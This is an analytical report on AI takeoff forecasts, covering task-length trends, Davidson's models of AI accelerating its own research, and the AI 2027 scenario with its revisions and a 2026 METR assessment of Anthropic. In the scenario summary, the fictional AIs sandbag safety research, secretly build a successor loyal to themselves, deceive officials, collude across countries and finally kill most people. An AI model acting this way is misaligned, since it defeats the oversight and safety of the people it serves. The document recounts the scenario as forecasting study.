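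Their main evidence for a rising tide is that models did only slightly worse on longer tasks. Starting from 60 per cent success, making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In METR's data on software and research tasks, success fell about four times as steeply with length, so the same increase would lower it by about 26 points. When success falls steeply with length, a better model can suddenly do tasks that were just too long for its predecessor.

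Mertens and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the slope. A model succeeds at a task if it completes a series of critical steps without a fatal mistake. If the number of these steps rises quickly with the length of the task, the success rate falls steeply. On this reading, the longer office tasks did not contain many more dependent steps than the shorter ones. Sable's plan has long chains of such steps, so METR's steeper curve is probably a better guide to it than the curve for the average office task.

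Steady progress on single tasks can produce a sharp rise in an AI's ability to complete a chain of them. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of five independent tasks would complete all five 8 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per task, that rises to 17 per cent, and at 88 to 97 per cent per task, to between 53 and 86 per cent.

The study also allows a rough check of the assumed gain of 100 points a quarter. Going from 60 to 70 per cent success in fifteen months equals a gain of about 60 chess rating points a year, and at that rate a 600-point change would take ten years. METR's steeper curve and its recent doubling time of 131 days give roughly 160 points a year, so the same change would take a little under four years. Both rates are well below the 400 points a year in the worked example, though AI could reach that rate if it sped up its own development.

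Neither figure measures progress against an opponent, because a work task does not get harder when somebody notices the AI doing it. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words, so the models did not have to search through files, deal with people over several weeks or hide what they were doing. Sable would also have to beat expert security teams, which is much harder than satisfying a manager.

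Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and across most kinds of work. If that continues, people will have years of experience with capable AI before anything like Sable appears, as MacAskill and Kraus expect. But dangerous skills that depend on the same general ability may also improve together, so the last may appear soon after the first.

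## Davidson's models of AI that speeds up AI research

In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how much AI could speed up its own development. In his model, an AI's abilities depend on its "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore helps as much as doubling the number of chips.

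Davidson's median guess was that training AI to do all cognitive work as well as human professionals would take 10^36 calculations with the algorithms of 2020. He guessed that AI able to do 20 per cent of that work, measured by its economic value, would need a ten-thousandth as many. The model's other main inputs are how fast spending on training, chips and research grows, and how much a given amount of research improves chips and algorithms.

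As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20 per cent of all cognitive work, it would be doing perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of the cognitive work in AI research. This would make that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this feedback cut the time AI took to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all cognitive work to 100 per cent to about two-fifths of what it would have been without the feedback.

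His median for that period was about three years. Effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year to close a 10,000-fold gap in three years. Davidson thought it would probably grow more than fivefold a year, and at fivefold the gap would take nearly six years to close. He thought hundredfold growth was possible, which would close the gap in two years. He still gave a 25 per cent chance that the period would last less than a year, partly because the gap might be much smaller than 10,000-fold.

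These odds depend on the assumptions. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so research would already be moving quickly when AI could do 20 per cent of the work in the whole economy. The chance of a takeoff within a year falls to 10 per cent if takeoff is measured from when AI can do 20 per cent of AI research to when it can do all of it. On the original definition, the chance rises to 40 per cent if full automation needs only about 10^31 calculations. Davidson thought in 2023 that AI able to do all cognitive work was unlikely by 2030. AI has since advanced faster than a requirement of 10^36 would suggest, so the 40 per cent estimate is probably a better guide to what his model implies now.

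The three-year estimate is for what AI could do, which may be far ahead of what people let it do. Davidson guessed that AI with acceptable aims would take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent of economic tasks, because of regulation, opposition from workers and caution. AI with hostile aims could ignore these once it was able to take over, so its effect on the world might grow much faster than its abilities. But Davidson expected AI to be capable of more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it could disempower humanity. He thought there was only about a 15 per cent chance that it would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy by then.

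### Progress with no new chips

Chip factories take years to build, which slows AI progress in models that include them. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if AI could do all AI research and the stock of hardware then stayed fixed.

They explain the idea with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to run twice as many AIs on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling needs three papers, two AIs can write them in six weeks, and progress speeds up. If it needs six papers, the work takes three months, and progress slows down. The dividing line is four papers, which take two months again because the work and the number of AIs have both doubled.

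The parameter r measures this as the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software has doubled in quality if the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or if the AIs have improved enough to produce the same gain in research.

The value of r determines whether doublings get quicker or slower. If doubling the total research doubles software r times, then doubling software once multiplies the total research by 2^(1/r). The total grows by that factor with every doubling of software, so the new research needed for each doubling also grows by that factor. But the AI workforce is twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so it gets through the work in half the time. This gives

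time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 25 months |
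| 1 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Nearly 5 years | 18 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, which is equivalent to a little under two years of recent AI progress. By Eth and Davidson's rough count, the capacity of leading AI systems already doubles about six times a year, including growth in hardware. Even at r = 2, the first year in the table brings only six doublings, about the same as a year of progress today. The explosion comes just afterwards, when the last three doublings together take a little over three weeks.

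The speed of the first doubling matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guess that AI systems doing the research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, every time in the table would be a quarter as long, so ten doublings would take ten months at r = 1. Progress could be very fast for a year even with r below 1. At r = 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year before progress became very slow.

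The speed of the first doubling depends on how much work the first automated researchers can do. In 2025, the computing power needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

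A software explosion could also get past many of the proposed controls on AI. Most of these track chips or apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and software can improve without more chips or more computation per model.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

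Eth and Davidson thought figures like these were too low for AI as a whole, because they leave out improvements made after the main training run and most gains in new capabilities. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, while AI researchers would be working with fixed hardware. They estimated a 30 to 60 per cent chance of a software explosion under these conditions if nobody deliberately prevented it.

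More recent estimates are also close to the dividing line of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running AI rather than training it, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can have. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07 with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last, and at the top it would take about a third less time. Cunningham and colleagues count both computing power and staff as research inputs. They assume that inputs and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

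Because r is so close to 1, small errors in the data can change whether the model predicts an explosion. Tadepalli also divides a cost trend from 2024 and 2025 by a staffing trend that began in late 2022, so the two growth rates cover different periods.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs computing power for experiments, not just ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

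Past progress may also have depended on growing hardware because some innovations help more in larger models. In a study that Tadepalli cites, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depended on the model's scale. Dividing only the growth that didn't depend on scale by Tadepalli's figure for research staff would give an r of about 0.1. That probably underestimates r in a software explosion, because AI researchers would start with very large clusters and could still discover methods that work only at that scale. But they could not keep moving to larger scales where nobody had yet looked for easy improvements.

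Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, that supply eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

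They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and labor are probably good substitutes. This test gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion if r were high enough.

Whitfill and Wu then counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, rather than its raw computing power, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

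The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had almost no data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much for research as for training its models. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. They call the findings on σ inconclusive. Even the favourable estimate of σ depends on how chip prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

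A σ below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, if researchers and computing power matter equally at first, an unlimited supply of researchers could raise research effort by a factor of up to 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This limit is twofold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold at 0.8 and about 500-fold at 0.9. A fast takeover would need progress to accelerate only until it produced AI that nobody could stop, so the size of the limit matters more than whether there is one.

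Eth and Davidson list several ways AI researchers might do more with the same chips. They could look for bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and choose the most informative experiments. They could concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. They could also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

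Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This helps only if researchers can still learn from small experiments. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as capable as the best ones, the gain disappears, because better algorithms also make the best models more capable. Eth and Davidson concede that once the best systems were equivalent to a "GPT-12", researchers might learn very little from experiments on something like GPT-3.

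The evidence does not rule out either outcome, but it makes the fastest rows of the table harder to believe. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which come from the same supply as the chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Training time and the limits of software

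Training time could also slow a software explosion. If every generation of AI took three months to train, developers couldn't produce a new generation every week, whatever the value of r. But they can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new algorithm made training 30 times as efficient, they could train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computation.

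If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75 per cent as long, they would fit into eight months. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make the period from the first fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. If the same range applied to the example above, ten doublings at r = 2 would take between 13 months and a little over three years.

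A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the algorithms are, so r must eventually fall towards zero. The limits of software may be far away, though. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 calculations in its first 30 years, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. AI training could therefore become about a hundred times as efficient just by matching human learning, and nothing suggests that human learning is the best possible.

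Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the total effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They combined guesses about the speed-up when AI first takes over all the research, the value of r (1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6) and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

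The difference between these two chances probably comes mostly from the limits on how far software can improve. At six doublings a year, three years of progress is 18 doublings. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the formula gives about eight months for those 18 doublings. Reaching ten years' worth of progress then takes only five more weeks, because the doublings have become so short.

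The distance to the limits is the least certain part of the estimate. It comes from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient AI could become than a human brain. One author later accepted in a comment that the range could reasonably be much wider, which would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

### Why partial automation spreads out the gains

The formula for r applies only once AI can do all AI research. Before then, AI does some of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest. If every task is necessary and people can switch between them freely, automating half of the work doubles the speed of research, automating 80 per cent makes it five times as fast, and 95 per cent makes it 20 times as fast. These figures assume that AI does its share instantly and that experiments cause no delay.

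The table shows how much progress each year would bring if AI automated 95 per cent of research, either all at once at the start of the fifth year or in stages over the previous three. The figures are in years of progress at today's rate and do not account for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Year | Progress with sudden automation | Share automated in the gradual case | Progress with gradual automation |
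|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 95% | 20 |

Progress becomes 20 times as fast from one year to the next if automation is sudden, but never speeds up by more than two and a half times in a year if it is gradual. If dangerous AI needed 20 years' worth of progress, in the sudden case it would arrive about ten months after research first sped up, and in the gradual case a little over three years after. Gradual automation would therefore give people much longer to notice the change and respond.

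But the dangerous AI would also arrive about eight months earlier in the gradual case, because partial automation would already have been speeding up research. Anyone who ignored this early acceleration would have less time than if it had never happened. The growing difficulty of finding improvements would slow progress in both cases. In the gradual case, people and AI would have found many of the easier improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for the final stage.

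The gradual stage might be short. Companies usually take years or decades to reorganise work around a machine that can do only part of a job. If AI went from doing a fifth of the tasks to doing all of them within a few years, many companies would not have time to reorganise before they could automate the whole job. Davidson thought this delay would narrow the gap between partial and full automation but not close it. The delay probably matters less in AI research than elsewhere, since AI companies can use their own models immediately and have a strong reason to do so.

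Tadepalli built a model in which people always do some of the research, but a shrinking share of it. The usual formula assumes that more AIs can substitute for better ones. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this by separating the share of research tasks that AI can do from how cheaply it can do them.

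A software explosion requires AI to learn new research tasks and to need less compute for each task, both fast enough. If AI cannot learn the remaining tasks, the people doing them limit the pace of research, however little compute the AI needs. As AI learns more tasks, the company also has to spread the same chips over more work unless each task takes less compute. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI learns new tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research that only people could do before.

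Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 per cent, AI learned new tasks quickly enough but did not become cheap enough. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. It also gives little weight to AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to research. Such AI could make an explosion more likely, and it is an important part of the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

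## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and loses control of the resulting AI. The story goes month by month and includes many numbers, so that people could later check how closely it matched events. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI.

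Kokotajlo and colleagues did not think the scenario was more likely than not to happen by 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four cases out of five.

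### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI systems help it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would without them. By March 2027 a model called Agent-3 codes as well as the best human, and OpenBrain runs enough copies to equal 50,000 such coders working at 30 times human speed. People still steer the research, because Agent-3 is weak at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn the right lessons from them. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research as a whole. It designs Agent-5, which reaches superintelligence in December.

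Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the story's dates in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. For each stage, they guessed how long human researchers would take to reach the next one without help from AI or more computing power for training. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make this software research.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Research speed multiplier | Human research needed to reach the next stage |
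|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the best human but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human but faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
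| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

Research that would take humans nineteen years takes about three and a half months if its speed rises steadily from 25 to 250 times the human rate. These multipliers apply only to software research. About half of past AI progress came from using more computing power, so making software research four times as fast only roughly doubles the overall pace.

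The multiplier of 25 comes mainly from small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined everyone at the company working 30 times as fast with the same number of chips, which would leave each person a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Informal polls of researchers suggested that this would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22 per cent of normal, so research would go about seven times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland tripled this because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and multiplied it by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the company's best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of the same AI would share blind spots, and got 26.

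Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a similar figure, 24, using a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies. But both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which came from asking eight researchers they knew. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried listing every way that AI researchers could save time and multiplying the gains together, as they had for the coder's multiplier of 5. This gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

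They were very uncertain. Even assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### From superintelligence to the takeover

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back. But China stole an earlier model in February and is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests rather than obey people.

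In an alternative ending, the committee votes to slow down, and the company shuts off Agent-4 and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. The United States keeps control of its AI, though partly through luck. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the team had tried to write a version in which people had more than two or three months to make the AI safe, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

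In AI 2027, if the companies keep racing, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in nine months, then waits another two and a half years before killing almost everyone. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the AIs wait because they are in no hurry and want to be almost certain that they could survive on their own.

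The robot economy makes this possible. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI plans the factories and directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

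In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor, which secretly serves them rather than their governments. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and people are in the way of further growth. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities. It no longer needs people to run mines or power stations, so it loses nothing by killing them.

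Kokotajlo and colleagues say this expansion resembles the conversion of factories during the Second World War but is about five times as fast. They note that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and assume that a robot economy could double in about a year on its own, or sooner if it trades with people. A million robots a month is still more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids even two years later, though the story's figure includes robots of every kind and a superintelligence runs the factories.

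The AI takes control long before it kills people, so the robot economy delays humanity's death without giving people more time to prevent it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. That is three months after the safety team's discovery, and eleven months after the team found that an earlier model might be able to escape and copy itself.

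The takeover in AI 2027 depends on Agent-5 deceiving almost everybody. In early 2028 it still needs human workers, and people still control the power supply and nuclear weapons. A government might be able to stop it at that point, but officials already rely on its advice and think the earlier warnings were mistaken.

### Criticism of the forecasting model

Much of the criticism concerned the method behind the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. It started from 15-minute tasks, completed with 80 per cent reliability, and a doubling time of about four and a half months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

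If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The AI would then be able to do tasks of any length by the end of 2028, including the longest tasks in AI research.

The authors defend this by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually curve upwards. This is a good reason to expect a curve, but it does not show when the curve will begin. When Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential trend instead in December 2025, his model's date for automated coding became five years later, 2034.

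Lifland revised the model in May 2025 in response to feedback, which moved its median from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced it in December, corrected more serious mistakes. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and had left out computing power for experiments. A programming error had also made AI speed up research too much in the years before full automation. With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the old one. The authors had also published a graph with a curve that did not match their model.

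Others doubted that research could go thousands of times faster. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes what a speed-up of 2,500 times might require. AI could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each gain would be remarkable, and the AI would need all four. Kokotajlo and Lifland had argued in the supplement that the best humans are far from the limit of research taste, and that better choice of experiments alone could contribute a factor of 1,000 or more, but nobody has evidence about research skill that far above the human range.

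The December model also estimated more carefully how quickly AI's research taste would improve, using data on how fast AI had passed through the human range at other skills. In the 2025 supplement, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed took roughly 30 per cent less time than the last. In the new model's median case, if better taste alone drove progress, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last. Progress still accelerated in 38 per cent of simulations. The revision therefore made a takeoff as fast as the story's less likely but did not rule it out.

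### How reality has compared

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. In July they added that later data put the figure nearer 75 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a leading coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85 per cent. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

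The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends much more on how far AI speeds up research, and its prediction about that was the furthest from reality.

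Meanwhile the authors' forecasts moved back and then forward again. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for automated coding.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April 2025 forecasts are for the superhuman coder. The later ones are for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table therefore slightly overstates the speed of progress forecast in 2026 relative to the original forecasts.

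In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, mainly because AI got better at coding faster than the forecasters had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of METR's doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to manage, from three years to one.

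In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods that did not rely on time horizons. One extended the growth in AI companies' revenue, and the other the growth in how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, and that the gain over their speed without AI was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. To reach that point, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and the authors now thought events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

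The starting figure was uncertain, though. A METR study had found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of four times. In the same update, the authors made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model by including the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can use a software improvement.

### The November 2026 update

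Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

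Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Making programmers 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by much less. In the *AI 2027* story, AI does not have this much effect until five months later.

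The authors combined an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today with several ways of projecting future progress, some of which use Anthropic's own data, because the estimate alone does not give a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Assume research taste keeps improving at its recent, faster rate | July or September 2027 |
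| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research and development is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff report that AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also suggested 2027, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens at all.

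The dates span about a year and a half. The earliest comes from the only method in the table that lets automation keep accelerating progress. In its median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. The date moved later when the authors also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold, because this ruled out many of the simulations with the fastest acceleration. The remaining methods mostly continue recent trends, so their dates could be too late if AI speeds up research further, or too early if the recent gains were unusually easy.

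Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's reports or METR's estimate, so they are not independent checks. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At 1.3 times, if AI still caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it would be multiplying the pace of progress by only about 1.2.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The authors considered changes to its settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One likely reason is that the December 2025 revision had sharply reduced how much AI could help before it automated all coding. On Kokotajlo's August estimates, AI would make coding about two and a half times as fast by November, but in the model people would still have to choose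 most of the experiments and wait for the results, so overall progress would speed up much less.

Such a large error also makes the February 2027 date less reliable. Keeping only the simulations that reached 1.7 leaves a small and unusual group. If the model is wrong about why AI is speeding up research, those simulations may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027.

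The November forecast also describes a weaker AI than the original story. The 2025 definition required a superhuman AI researcher to work 30 times as fast as the best human researchers, with 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The newer definition requires only that AI can match a team of the best humans. An AI that meets the newer definition could therefore arrive in 2027 without speeding up research 25-fold, and superintelligence could take much longer to follow than the four months in the story.

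## The measured speed-up of research at Anthropic in 2026

The November forecasts drew on an unusually close study of an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

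The data covered models that Anthropic had never released, but METR did not ask to try those models itself. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the records included the date when most employees could first use each model, so METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove non-public information from the published text, but METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions.

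Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Most fitted the data about equally well, and the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With a speed-up of 1.1, a year of work would have produced only about five extra weeks of progress.

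When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration did not happen.

The unreleased models make it less likely that the speed-up was a temporary jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise the same pace as before. The newer internal models continued the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

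The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make its later pace look more impressive, but AI as a whole was already moving quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins. That acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, when AI did little AI research, so a new way of training models can nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop.

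### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

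Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks, among other material. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

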